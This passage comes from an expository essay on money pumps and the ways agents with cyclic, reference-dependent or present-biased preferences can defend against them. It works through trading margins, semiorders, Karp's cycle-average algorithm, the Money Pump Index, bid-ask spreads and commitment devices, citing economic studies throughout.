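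They also argue that whatever makes people favor their current holding should make cycles less likely, since every step in a cycle means giving up what one has. This is true of a single swap and its reversal, but not necessarily of longer cycles. The person in the eight-trade pump is also reluctant to give things up and would refuse to reverse any of the trades.

A better argument is that a theory of ordinary consumer choice can exclude cycles and still fit the evidence on reference points. Munro and Sugden go through a list of observed effects of reference points on choices among goods, and find that diminishing sensitivity to losses, the assumption that allows cycles, is not needed to explain any of them. Tversky and Kahneman had carried this assumption over from their earlier theory of choices between gambles, where there is evidence for it.

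Their theory also needs this protection more than a theory with slow-moving reference points would. They note that owning a mug or a chocolate bar for a few minutes is enough to change people's preferences, and cite some evidence that people fail to predict such changes. The eight-trade pump relies on this kind of updating.

To show that their assumptions can hold together, Munro and Sugden construct a family of preferences that depend on the holding and contain no cycles. In one member of this family, a person with 16 apples and 16 oranges accepts a bundle of *a* apples and *o* oranges only if

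16/√*a* + 16/√*o* ≤ 8.

This person demands at least 20 apples to give up seven oranges. But a long-run ranking, which doesn't depend on the holding, orders bundles by √*a* + √*o*, and by that ranking nine apples would be enough. Swapping seven oranges for 20 apples raises the long-run total from 8 to 9, and the person would not then swap back.

In this family, every willing exchange for a different bundle raises long-run value, so a fixed scale again prevents the pump. More generally, Munro and Sugden find that if the preferences at each reference point are smooth enough, ruling out cycles guarantees that such a long-run ranking exists. Their theory is therefore closer to Masatlioglu and Ok's than it first appears. In both, a person's willingness to trade depends on what they hold, but every strict improvement they accept moves them up a single fixed scale.

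### Expectations as the reference point

People sometimes feel a loss without giving up anything they have. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 is likely to be disappointed. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, therefore count gains and losses from what a person recently expected. The utility of an outcome c, given an expected outcome r, is

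u(c | r) = m(c) + n(c | r),

where m is the ordinary value of the outcome and n is the feeling of gain or loss, added up across goods.

Expectations have to be realistic. In a *personal equilibrium*, the person expects to carry out a plan and, given that expectation, wants to carry it out. Several plans may meet this condition, and a *preferred personal equilibrium* is the one the person likes best when forming expectations.

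Suppose a pair of shoes is worth $100 to a shopper, who also feels gains and losses relative to what she expected. A gain adds its value a second time, and a loss subtracts a further three times its value. If she expects to buy the shoes, going without them loses her $100 of value plus $300 for the felt loss, while the money she keeps counts double, so she will pay up to $200. If she expects not to buy, the shoes are worth $200 to her, but every dollar she spends counts as four, so she will pay at most $50. At any price between $50 and $200, she will do whatever she expected to do.

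Personal equilibrium alone leaves her open to exploitation. A trader persuades her to expect to buy the shoes for $190, and she buys them. Later he persuades her to expect to sell them back for $60. Failing to sell would now feel like losing $240, while keeping the shoes would feel worth only $200, so she sells and ends up $130 poorer with no shoes. This works only if she doesn't know about the second offer when she makes the first trade. If she expected this outcome from the start, refusing both offers would feel like a gain, so she would refuse them.

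Preferred personal equilibrium removes this danger when outcomes are certain and felt gains and losses are proportional to changes in value. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that the person then chooses the outcome with the highest ordinary value. The shopper buys only if the price is at most $100 and sells only if it is at least $100. This rules out cycles because the person makes the same choices as someone with no reference point.

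With diminishing sensitivity the protection is weaker. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that if someone would trade a riskless outcome they expected for another, they would not want to trade back once they expected the new one. This rules out cycles of two outcomes but not longer ones. The eight-trade pump can still work if the person comes to expect each new holding before the next offer. Ordinary value now counts against each trade, so the pump works only if feelings of gain and loss have more than 7.4 times their original weight. But if the trader makes every quantity a hundred times smaller, 0.74 times the original weight is enough, because the square root is steep near zero.

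A cycle can also leave the theory with no personal equilibrium, meaning no option that the person could expect and then choose. This happens if A, B and C are all available and someone who expected A would take C, someone who expected C would take B, and someone who expected B would take A. Freeman (2016), in *Preferred Personal Equilibrium and Simple Choices*, assumes that every menu has a personal equilibrium, and notes that this requires the underlying comparisons to contain no cycles. So when only the listed options are available, this assumption excludes cycles much as Munro and Sugden's does. Guney and Richter don't need to assume that an equilibrium exists, because with non-negative switching costs the option with the highest utility is always one.

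Uncertainty brings a further difficulty, even when felt gains and losses are proportional to value. Freeman gives an example with the same weights as the shopper's and three options:

- $1,000 for certain
- an even chance of $2,900 or nothing
- a one-in-four chance of $2,000, a one-in-four chance of $4,100, and otherwise nothing

A person offered only the first two options takes the $1,000, but they choose the second option when the third is added. Someone who expects the $1,000 would then prefer the third option, which has a utility of 1,050 from that reference point. They therefore can't realistically expect to take the $1,000. The second option is the better of the two plans they could carry out, but its utility is only 0 because the possible disappointment cancels the expected winnings.

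A trader who reached this person before their expectations had formed could therefore charge almost $1,000 for a promise not to offer the third option. The person would pay and then take the $1,000, which they could have chosen without paying the trader. As in the Upfront Money Pump, they pay because they can't count on themselves to refuse a later offer, but here their preferences among outcomes that are certain aren't cyclic.

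## Trading only when the gain exceeds a margin

In the previous section's models, an agent's holdings affect how it judges an offer. In a simpler defense, holdings don't affect the judgment, but the agent trades only when the gain exceeds a minimum, called its trading margin. Loss aversion with a constant multiplier acts as a margin proportional to the value of what the agent gives up. A fixed margin is easier to analyze, and we can calculate exactly how large it must be to stop every pump.

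### Differences too small to notice

Standard utility theory assumes that people can detect any difference in utility, however small. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped this assumption. In the simplest version of his *semiorder*, a person prefers x to y only if

u(x) > u(y) + t,

where t is a threshold below which the person notices no difference. In the general version, the threshold can vary along the scale.

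Luce illustrated this with someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Suppose we prepare 401 cups, starting at one cube and adding a hundredth of a cube each time until we reach five. The person can't tell neighboring cups apart and is indifferent between them, but prefers the first cup to the last, so indifference isn't transitive. The earlier coffee drinker, who could taste only the difference between one lump and three, fits the same model if each extra lump adds 3 to utility and the threshold is 5. Neighboring cups then differ by 3, which is below the threshold, and the first and third differ by 6, which is above it.

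Strict preferences in a semiorder never form a cycle, because each step to a preferred option raises u by more than the threshold. Whether a trader can exploit the person therefore depends on what the person does when they notice no difference between two options.

One possibility is a second criterion. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth who chooses the cup with less sugar whenever two cups taste the same. This person prefers one lump to two and two lumps to three, but three lumps to one, which is a cycle. The professor's preferences have the same structure, since he chooses by salary unless the difference is small, in which case he chooses by prestige.

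Without a second criterion, the agent can either accept or refuse swaps that make no noticeable difference. Suppose the threshold is 5 and a trader offers ten swaps in a row, each available only if the agent accepted the one before.

| Rule | Ten swaps, each 4 worse | Ten swaps, each 4 better |
|---|---|---|
| Accept unless noticeably worse | Loses 40 | Gains 40 |
| Accept only if noticeably better | Loses nothing | Misses 40 |

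The accepting agent loses less if it remembers what it started with and also refuses anything noticeably worse than that. It then stops after one swap, because the next would leave it 8 below its original holding. The refusing agent would miss nothing if all ten improvements were available from the start, because it could move straight to the best one, which is worth 40 more.

An agent can also detect small differences indirectly. Gustafsson points out that a cup with one lump tastes different from a cup with three, whereas a cup with two lumps does not. The drinker can infer that the one-lump and two-lump cups differ, even though they taste the same. An agent with a threshold of 5 could use this method on an offer that is 4 worse than its holding if it had a third option, say one worth 3 more than its holding. It can't tell that option from its holding, but it can tell that the option is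 better than the offer, since they differ by 7. It can then infer that the offer is worse than its holding.

### Allowing for errors of judgment

A sharp threshold is an idealization, since people who compare nearly identical things often give different answers on different occasions. Another approach is to assume that the agent has a consistent scale of value but reads it with some error:

judged gain = true gain + error,

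where the error is never more than e in either direction. Suppose the agent accepts a trade only if the judged gain is greater than e.

- If it accepts, the true gain is greater than e − e = 0.
- If it refuses, the true gain is at most e + e = 2e.

Every trade the agent accepts is therefore a true gain, so no series of trades can leave it with a worse version of what it started with. But it sometimes refuses true gains of up to 2e.

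For example, a stamp collector who can judge the gain from a swap to within $3 should trade only when the gain looks greater than $3. The collector may refuse a swap that gains $5, because it may look like $2, but will always accept one that gains $7, because it will look like at least $4. If all errors within the range are equally likely, the collector accepts a swap that gains $3 half the time. More generally, if e is the largest possible error, the collector accepts a swap that gains g, for g between 0 and 2e, with probability g/(2e).

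A smaller margin would not be safe in the worst case. Suppose two stamps have the same value, but the collector always overrates the one on offer by $3. With a margin of $1, the collector would pay almost $2 to swap one for the other and almost $2 to swap back.

The guarantee also holds only if the limit on errors is correct. If one judgment in a hundred is off by more than $3, a trader who makes hundreds of offers will probably find some that the collector badly overrates, and the collector is most likely to accept those.

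### The smallest margin that stops every pump

The collector has a consistent scale of value beneath the errors, but the professor may not. A margin can still protect the professor. Let W(a, b) be the most an agent would pay to swap a for b if it had no margin. It is negative if the agent would have to be paid to swap. We assume W(a, b) doesn't change with the agent's wealth or past trades. An agent with a margin of m pays at most W(a, b) − m.

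If a trader leads the agent around a cycle of k swaps, the most the trader can collect is

(sum of W around the cycle) − k · m.

This is zero or less exactly when m is at least the average W around the cycle. To be safe from every pump, the agent therefore needs a margin of at least the largest average around any cycle. This margin is also enough, because any series of swaps that returns to its starting point breaks up into cycles.

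Suppose the professor would pay up to $3 to swap A for C, $2 to swap C for B, and $1 to swap B for A. To reverse any of these swaps, he would have to receive the same amount. The table shows the most he would pay with different margins.

| Margin | A for C | C for B | B for A | Trader's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $3 | $2 | $1 | $6 |
| $1 | $2 | $1 | $0 | $3 |
| $2 | $1 | $0 | −$1 | $0 |

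He would pay an average of $2 per swap around this cycle. A swap and its reversal average zero, and going around the cycle backward averages −$2, so $2 is the smallest safe margin. He would pay $3 for C without a margin, so he still pays $1 for it with this one. But a trader has to return that dollar to get him to swap B for A.

Because only the average matters, a longer cycle doesn't require a larger margin. If the agent would pay at most $20 for each swap, a $20 margin is enough for the cycle of a hundred options and for a cycle of three. An agent that instead relies on noticing when an option comes up again loses more as the cycle gets longer.

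The same calculation applies to the agents with a threshold of 5, if we measure utility in dollars. The agent that accepts anything not noticeably worse in effect overpays by $5 on every swap, so its largest cycle average is 5 and it needs a margin of $5. The agent that accepts only noticeable improvements underpays by $5, so its average is −5 and it already demands $5 more than it needs for protection.

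### A scale of value that no accepted trade lowers

When the margin is large enough, there is a scale v on which the value of the agent's holding plus its money never falls in a trade it accepts. Let v(b) be the most that a trader could collect in total while leading the agent to b from whichever starting point is best for the trader, with starting at b counted as zero. This maximum exists because, without a pump, leading the agent around a cycle never adds to the trader's total.

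Any route to a can be extended to b, so

v(b) ≥ v(a) + W(a, b) − m.

The agent pays at most W(a, b) − m for the swap, so v rises by at least the amount paid. Conversely, if such a scale exists, the changes in v sum to zero around any cycle, so the average W over the cycle is at most m.

With a $2 margin, the professor's scale is v(A) = 0, v(B) = 1 and v(C) = 1. He pays up to $1 for C, swaps C for B for free, and demands $1 to return to A. A pump would bring him back to A with less money, which would lower the total.

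The general result comes from graph theory. Let each option be a point and each swap an arrow with length m − W(a, b). A pump is then a circuit with negative total length. A *potential* gives each point a number that rises along each arrow by no more than the arrow's length. The textbook chapters *Paths and Flows* credit Gallai with observing in 1958 that a potential exists exactly when no circuit has negative length. Here, the potential is −v.

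Thomas (2010) shows in *Detecting Negative Cost Cycles in a Digraph* that the Moore-Bellman-Ford algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, finds either a potential or a negative circuit. Running it once for any proposed margin therefore produces either a scale that proves the agent is safe (the potential) or a series of trades that would pump it (the negative circuit).

Using the scale can also reduce the gains the agent misses. A flat margin applies to every swap, so one bad cycle makes the agent too cautious everywhere. With a $2 margin, the professor demands $5 to swap C back for A, although he would be content with $3. He could instead pay at most the smaller of W and the rise in v for each swap. He would then accept $3, since v falls by only 1. His payments around the original cycle would stay the same, and he would still be safe. But he would have to know the whole scale, rather than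 the single number a flat margin requires.

### Finding the largest cycle average

Checking every cycle is impractical even for a moderate number of options. Kader (2026) calculates in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* that 25 options have more than a trillion possible cycles of ten steps.

Karp (1978) found a way to get the answer without listing the cycles. His algorithm finds the smallest cycle average, and reversing the signs gives the largest. Dasdan and Gupta describe it as one of the fastest and most common methods for both problems. For n options, the version for the largest average works like this:

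1. For each option, find the highest total W over any series of exactly k swaps that ends there, for every k from 0 to n. Each total builds on the totals for one swap fewer.
2. For each option and each k below n, subtract the k-swap total from the n-swap total and divide by n − k. Keep the lowest result for each option.
3. The highest of these results is the largest cycle average.

For the professor's three contracts, the totals are:

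| Final contract | 0 swaps | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 3 swaps | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |

The highest result is 2, which matches the direct calculation. The method works because a series of n swaps among n options must visit some option twice, so it contains a cycle. Its running time grows with the number of options times the number of possible swaps. For 25 options with every swap possible, that product is only 15,000.

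A similar result holds for percentage margins. In the analytic hierarchy process, a method for ranking options, people judge how many times better each option is than each other option. These ratios may be inconsistent. Suppose someone judges C to be twice as good as A, B to be 1.5 times as good as C, and A to be 1.125 times as good as B. The product of these ratios is 3.375, so their geometric mean is the cube root of 3.375, which is 1.5. This person is safe if they trade only when what they get seems at least 1.5 times as good as what they give up.

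*The Analytic Hierarchy Process, Max Algebra and Multi-objective Optimisation* (2012) describes the largest geometric mean as an eigenvalue of the table of ratios, in an algebra where taking the maximum replaces addition. The matching eigenvector gives each option a positive score, which in this example is 1 for A and 4/3 for both B and C. The logarithms of these scores form the same kind of scale as v.

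### Estimating the margin from purchases

Shopping records can be evidence of what someone would pay for a swap. If a shopper buys one basket for $11 when another would have cost $8, Kader infers that upgrading from the cheaper basket is worth at least $3 to them. His example with three purchases contains three cycles that a trader could exploit.

| Baskets in the cycle | Total the trader could collect | Average per swap | Share of spending |
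|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $5 | $2.50 | 25% |
| 2 and 3 | $3 | $1.50 | 12.5% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | $7 | $2.33 | 20% |

This shopper would need a margin of at least $2.50 per swap. It might have to be larger, because the purchases show only the minimum value of each upgrade to the shopper.

The last column is the Money Pump Index, which Echenique and colleagues proposed in 2011 to measure how inconsistent a consumer is. They recommend taking the mean or median across cycles, but protection depends on the largest value, so here a margin of 25 percent of the price of the basket the shopper is acquiring would be enough. Smeulders and colleagues adapted Karp's algorithm in 2013 to find the largest value.

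The index counts only cycles in which the shopper could have afforded the alternative at every step. A trader can sometimes do better by losing a little on one swap to gain more on the others. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) includes these cases. In its example, a shopper buys one unit of the first good and two of the second when the prices are $1 and $2, then two of the first and one of the second when the prices are $2 and $1. She spends $5 each time, but she could have bought the same two baskets in the opposite order for $4 each. A trader who knows her plans can buy the baskets in the cheaper order and sell them to her in the order she wants, making $2.

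Lanier and colleagues prove that the most a trader could make in this way equals the least utility, measured in money, that the shopper could have wasted across all the well-behaved utility functions she might have. If a trader could make nothing, some utility function, added to her remaining money, explains all her purchases. That function corresponds to the scale v for an agent that needs no margin. If a trader could make money, the shopper would be wasting at least that much even if no trader ever approached her.

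### Fees and bid-ask spreads

Trading costs can act as a margin that someone else imposes. Suppose the dean must pay a notary $2 for every new contract. The professor, with no margin of his own, pays the dean $6 per round, all of which the dean pays to the notary. In general, a pump makes no profit if the fee per trade is at least as large as the largest cycle average. The dean does no better if the professor pays the notary instead, because the professor will then offer the dean $2 less per contract.

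However, the fee doesn't protect the professor's money as a margin would. If the dean did run the pump, the professor would still lose $6 per round. A margin only makes an agent turn down some trades, whereas an agent pays a fee on every trade it accepts.

Even without a dean, the professor could lose money to fees. If he could swap contracts freely in an open market for a fee of 50 cents, he would go around the cycle, paying the notary $1.50 per round. If the fee were $1.50, he would stop at B after paying twice, because swapping B for A is worth only $1 to him. So a fee stops him from cycling on his own once it exceeds the least he would pay for any swap in the cycle, but it must reach the average he would pay per swap to make the pump unprofitable for a dean who subsidizes some of the swaps. If the dean gets a share of the fees, even a fee that high may not deter him.

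An agent can also set a margin by quoting a bid-ask spread, buying at one price and selling only at a higher one. Suppose a mug is worth $5 to someone whose estimate of its value varies from $4 to $6 from day to day. Without a spread, a trader could sell them the mug for $6 when their estimate is highest and buy it back for $4 when it is lowest. If they instead buy for $1 less than their estimate and sell for $1 more, the trader can do no better than sell the mug for $5 and buy it back for $5. The safe spread is $2, twice the largest error, because it has to cover an error of up to $1 in each trade. This pricing could look like an endowment effect.

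### Preferences too small to act on

The money pump works only if the agent would pay at least a tiny amount to swap an option for one it strictly prefers. Gustafsson calls this premise Unidimensional Continuity of Preference: someone who prefers X to Y also prefers some slightly worse version of X to Y.

The premise means that W is positive for every swap the agent strictly prefers. An agent with cyclic preferences therefore has at least one cycle with a positive average and needs a positive margin. Without the premise, an agent could prefer C to A, B to C, and A to B but refuse to pay even a cent for any swap. Its payments around the cycle would average zero, so it would be safe without a margin.

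A semiorder can satisfy the premise. Someone with a threshold of 5 prefers an option only if it is more than 5 better, so they would still prefer it after paying some small amount. They are safe from the dean's original pump because their strict preferences contain no cycle. They may still suffer the creeping loss if they accept changes for the worse that are too small to notice.

The professor with a $2 margin won't swap B for A even for free, though he prefers A and would pay $1 for the swap without the margin. Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice applies too, since the professor turns down something he prefers, all things considered. One could reply that a preference worth less than the margin isn't really a preference. If we count only the swaps he would pay for after subtracting the $2, only the preference for C over A remains, and the cycle disappears.

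The margin also protects the professor when he looks ahead. At the last offer in the Upfront Money Pump, he would accept C because it is worth $3 more to him than A. He would therefore accept B one step earlier, because B is worth $2 more to him than C. At the first offer, paying to keep A instead of ending up with B would gain him less than $1. This is below his margin, so he declines and gets B for free.

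This works for any finite series of offers the professor knows in advance, including repeated offers. At each offer, he compares the final outcomes of accepting and refusing, and accepts only if the gain is at least the margin. His choice therefore never leads to a lower total of v and money than refusing would. Since refusing every offer would leave him with A and all his money, he can't end up with A and less money. In the Upfront Money Pump, he does end up with B, although he prefers A to B by only $1.

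## Foreseeing one's own changes of preference over time

The professor's safe margin depends on his preferences staying the same between offers. Many people's preferences change predictably. In February, almost anyone would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 than eight hours on April 15, but when April 1 comes, most people would put the work off. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), use this example to introduce *present bias*, a tendency to give the earlier of two moments more weight as it gets closer. Someone with present bias may have complete and transitive preferences on any given day, but a trader can still exploit them by making one offer early and another late.

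### The beta-delta formula

The weight people give to a future date can depend on the date itself or on how far away it is. In an example from *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz 1955), someone looks forward to drinking champagne on September 26. If the date matters because it is their birthday, it matters equally whenever they think about it, but if it matters less only because it is far away, it will matter more as it approaches. Strotz shows that people who keep reconsidering their plans will generally stick to them only if each further day of delay reduces the weight by the same percentage.

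The standard formula for present bias adds one number to this constant rate. At time t, a person values a series of present and future utilities as

U_t = u_t + β · (δ · u_{t+1} + δ² · u_{t+2} + …).

Here δ is the ordinary discount factor for each period of delay, and β is an extra discount on everything that isn't immediate. If β = 1, the person's plans are consistent. If β is less than 1, the person weighs two future dates against each other using only δ until the earlier one arrives, and then discounts the later one by β as well.

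Strotz called people who don't recognize this problem spendthrifts. Those who do recognize it can either bind their future behavior, which he called precommitment, or choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. In 1968, the economist Robert Pollak sharpened the distinction by separating naive agents, who don't know that their preferences will change, from sophisticated agents, who do (Borissov, Pakhnin and Wendner, 2021, *The Neoclassical Growth Model with Time-Inconsistent Decision Making and Perfect Foresight*).

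### Paying to switch and paying to switch back

Suppose an agent has β = ½ and δ = 1, so it counts everything after today at half its value, however far away it is. The agent holds a reward of 100 due on day 10, and a trader offers to swap it for 150 due on day 11.

| When the agent judges | 100 on day 10 | 150 on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 50 | 75 |
| Day 10 | 100 | 75 |

On day 1, the swap is worth 25 to the agent, so it pays a fee of 5. On day 10, it can have 100 at once or wait a day for a reward now worth 75. Swapping back is also worth 25, so a naive agent pays another 5. It ends up with its original reward, having paid 10. The trader could have charged almost 25 each time, and can start again with rewards due on days 20 and 21. Ainslie, in *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing*, describes the general scheme, in which a competitor repeatedly buys from a person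 when her valuation dips and sells back to her when it rises.

Some of the earlier defenses work here. An agent with a trading margin of 25 would refuse to pay for either swap. The narrow stopping rule would allow the first swap but not the second, because having 100 after losing 10 is a souring of what the agent started with. The agent would then get the 150 it wanted on day 1, but on day 10 it would have to act against its preference, as a resolute agent would.

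A sophisticated agent avoids the loss without a rule of this kind. It predicts that if it pays 5 on day 1, it will pay again on day 10 and end up with 95. On day 1, that prospect is worth ½ · 95 − 5 = 42.5, while keeping the original reward is worth 50. The agent therefore refuses the first swap and pays nothing, but it also doesn't get the 150.

The agent would do better if it could make the first swap binding. A guaranteed 150 is worth 75 on day 1, or 70 after the fee, so the agent would pay up to 20 more for a contract that stops it from switching back. A high fee for the second swap would work equally well. If the trader charged more than 25, the agent would not want to switch back on day 10 and, knowing this, would pay for the first swap without a contract.

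The amounts in this example, including the fees, stand for enjoyment at the time, not bank transfers. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) emphasize that present bias applies to utility, not directly to money. Someone with savings can spend the same amount on day 10 whichever payment is coming, so they have little reason to give up 50 to receive money a day sooner. Present bias can even lead people to delay receiving money. A sophisticated person may defer a payment so that they can't spend it yet, and a naive person may keep putting off the effort of organizing their retirement savings.

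### When awareness helps and when it hurts

The sophisticated agent does better than the naive one in the pump, but O'Donoghue and Rabin's 1999 paper shows that this is not always so. In its examples, a cinema shows a mediocre movie this Saturday, a good one the next, then a great one, and finally one with Johnny Depp. The movies are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to someone with β = ½ and δ = 1. In the first example, this person must miss one of the movies to write a report, which brings the same later benefit whenever they write it. In the second, they have a coupon for one movie and can't afford another.

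Each cell below gives the value of that week's movie, then half the value of the movie the person expects to miss (or see) if they wait.

| Saturday | Report, naive | Report, sophisticated | Coupon, naive | Coupon, sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 or 2.5: waits | 3 or 2.5: waits | 3 or 6.5: waits | 3 or 2.5: goes |
| 2 | 5 or 4: waits | 5 or 6.5: writes | 5 or 6.5: waits | 5 or 4: would go |
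| 3 | 8 or 6.5: waits | 8 or 6.5: would wait | 8 or 6.5: goes | 8 or 6.5: would go |
| 4 | 13: must write | 13: would have to write | 13: coupon already gone | 13: would go |

The naive person puts off the report each week, expecting to write it the next Saturday, and misses the best movie. The sophisticated person writes it on the second Saturday and misses only the good movie, because they know that waiting longer would mean missing the best one. Someone without present bias would write it on the first Saturday.

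With the coupon, the naive person's mistaken confidence helps. They wait for the Depp movie until the third Saturday, then give in and see the great one. The sophisticated person knows they would give in on the third Saturday, and therefore also on the second, so they see the mediocre movie right away. The professor in Rabinowicz's centipede lost his raise through the same kind of backward reasoning.

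Even a slight bias can cause large losses if it operates many times. Suppose β = 0.9 and the cost of a task grows by 10 percent a week for 25 weeks. Since 0.9 · 1.1 = 0.99, a naive person always prefers to do the task next week and ends up doing it at almost ten times the original cost. A sophisticated person delays by at most one week. If a reward grows at the same rate instead, the naive person waits until the second-to-last week and loses little, while the sophisticated person takes it in the first week. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, for activities a person does once, a small bias can cause severe losses only for naive people when costs are immediate, and only for sophisticated people when rewards are immediate.

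The pattern can change when people do the activity more than once. Suppose a person with β = ½ can see movies worth 6, 11 and 21 on successive Saturdays. With one coupon, a sophisticated person uses it on the first movie. With two, they skip the first movie and see the other two, because they know that if they used one coupon now, they would use the other next week and miss the best movie. Waiting is a free way to commit themselves to seeing it. A naive person with two coupons sees the first two movies.

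Sophistication can also make people accept a sure loss. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a person with β = ½ must do something once in the next three periods. Doing it in period 1 brings no reward and costs 1 later. Doing it in period 2 brings an immediate 5 but costs 8 later. Doing it in period 3 brings 1 and costs nothing. The sophisticated person does it in period 1, although period 3 is better, because they know that if they waited, they would give in to temptation in period 2.

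A trader could exploit the same weakness by planning to offer this person 5 tomorrow in exchange for 8 the day after. Tomorrow the offer will look worth 5 − 4 = 1, so they will accept it. Today it looks like a loss of 1.5, so they would pay the trader up to 1.5 not to make it. As in the Upfront Money Pump, foresight leads them to pay for something they could have had by refusing every offer.

### Partial naivety

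A *partially naive* agent knows that it has a present bias but underestimates it, so its predicted β lies between its true β and 1. Suppose the agent in the switching pump has a true β of 0.5 and a predicted β of 0.7. On day 1, it expects that on day 10 it will value the 150 at 105, which is more than the 95 it would get by paying to switch back. It therefore pays the first fee and loses as much as a fully naive agent. It would foresee switching back only if its predicted β were below about 0.63, which means recognizing more than about 73 percent of its bias.

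Partial awareness can also make an agent buy a commitment that fails. Suppose the predicted β is 0.6. If switching back costs 5, the agent correctly expects to switch back, so it refuses the first swap. If switching back costs 15, the agent expects to compare 85 with 90 and wait for the larger reward, so it makes the first swap. On day 10, it instead compares 85 with 75 and switches back, losing 20 in total despite the higher exit fee that was meant to protect it.

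Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, measured both numbers. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates, and predicted their future choices. They chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which implies a β of about 0.83. By comparing the predictions with their later choices, Augenblick and Rabin estimate that participants understood no more than 24 percent of their present bias. That corresponds to a predicted β of about 0.96, so on average participants expected to have almost no present bias.

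Experiments may understate how large present bias is in some everyday decisions, because they often carry out only one of a participant's many choices, picked at random. In an experiment by Reddinger (2025), workers divided about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing once two days before the workday and again when the work was imminent. Their present bias was far greater when the decision was certain to take effect.

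### Why traders don't pump everyone

If people understand so little of their present bias, they should be easy to exploit. *Does hyperbolic discounting really exist?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks why there seems to be so little actual money-pumping. It gives the possible example of a subscription that starts cheap and becomes expensive. People sign up intending to reconsider when the price rises, but put it off.

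Competition may explain part of the puzzle. If one trader charges 5 to switch rewards, a rival can charge 4, and so on until the fee only covers the rival's costs. If there are no costs, even a naive agent can switch to the 150 and back without losing anything. Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove in *Safety in Markets* that in a competitive market without such frictions, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with, whatever they believe about their own future behavior. The result requires preferences that are separable over time. A monopolist could still exploit the same consumers, so the result doesn't help anyone who can trade only with the dean.

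Transaction costs weaken the protection. If every swap requires a notary, the naive agent pays the notary twice and ends up with what it originally held, minus the fees. A sophisticated agent would foresee this and not make the first swap. An earlier version of the paper, by Yariv and Laibson (2004), finds that when trading is costly, such losses are plausible only for people with inaccurate beliefs about their future behavior.

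In some cases, naive and sophisticated people make the same choices. Suppose a naive person with β = ½ and δ = 1 has a cake to eat over three days, and their utility each day is the logarithm of how much they eat. On the first day, they plan to eat a half, a quarter and a quarter. On the second day, they change their mind and eat a third of the original cake, leaving a sixth for the last day. A sophisticated person with the same preferences foresees this change but still eats a half, a third and a sixth. Someone with a fixed utility function that gave the three days weights of 3, 2 and 1 would eat the same amounts without changing their plan.

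*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) identifies wider classes of preferences with this property. Selden and Wei conclude that nobody can manipulate such a consumer into poverty through market trades, even though changing tastes generally leave people open to money pumps. As with reference-dependent preferences, the consumer is protected because a single fixed scale underlies the choices.

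### Loss or price of a defense?

Strotz noted that people often pay to bind themselves. They put money into Christmas savings clubs with low returns, and he himself chose to spread his salary over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. The economist David Laibson lists pensions, early-withdrawal penalties on retirement accounts, and assets that are hard to sell, such as homes, as other ways to do this. Ainslie reports that even pigeons and rats can learn to use devices whose only effect is to prevent their own later changes of preference.

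To judge whether such payments are losses, suppose the agent in the switching pump pays 5 for the swap and another 10 to make it binding.

| Point of view | Keeping the 100 | Getting the 150 after paying 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 50 | 60 |
| Day 10, with the fees already spent | 100 | 75 |
| Every day weighted equally | 100 | 135 |

The agent gets something different from what it could have kept for free, so the payment isn't a sure loss in the money-pump sense. It is a cost of present bias, since an agent without this bias would get the same 150 for 5. The payment is worth making from every point of view in the table except that of day 10.

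O'Donoghue and Rabin think that weighting all periods equally is usually the right way to judge welfare. Strotz was less sure that any single view has authority. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers, each of whom controls an estate for a year and then dies. Still, he trusted people to divide their resources among future years that were not too close. By that standard, the preferences on day 1 deserve more weight than those on day 10, because on day 1 both rewards are still some way off.

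The payment is harder to defend when it only removes a temptation, as when the agent pays the trader not to offer a bad loan. The agent then ends up with less than if it had refused the loan, as a resolute agent would.

Commitment also removes options that might be useful later. Suppose an emergency on day 10 might make a reward on day 11 worthless. If the chance of this is more than about 27 percent, the agent won't pay 5 for a binding swap, even if the contract itself is free. Strotz thought this kind of uncertainty explains why people don't bind themselves more often.

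Field evidence suggests that many people who choose commitments don't need them or don't understand them. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered gym-attendance contracts in an experiment with 1,248 people. The contracts restricted later choices or imposed penalties, and offered no financial gain. Many people took contracts to go more often, and their attendance rose significantly. But about half of these people also accepted contracts to go less often. Taking a contract had little to do with how much present bias people had or thought they had.

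When Carrera and colleagues gave people information that made them more aware of their inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. This is surprising if awareness makes people want commitment. Perhaps people who had underestimated their bias realized that the penalties would be too weak to hold them, just as an exit fee of 15 doesn't hold the agent that pays it. Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering the contracts made participants worse off overall, and that simple subsidies for exercise could produce the same average change in behavior more efficiently.

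### The current holding as a commitment

People can sometimes avoid temptation by keeping what they have. Barokas (2021), in *Self-Control Preferences and Status-Quo Bias*, models an agent for whom actively choosing can require self-control, which lowers the agent's utility. The agent can avoid this loss by keeping the status quo. In this model, status quo bias comes from temptation, not from a change in the agent's underlying scale of value.

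Suppose a diner has a salad worth 5 to her. She could give it up and choose from a buffet with fruit worth 6 and a tempting cake worth 3, but the effort of resisting the cake would make the fruit worth 2 less to her. The buffet is therefore worth 6 − 2 = 4, so she keeps the salad. If the buffet had only fruit, she would give up the salad for it. She would also pay up to 1 for someone to remove the cake.

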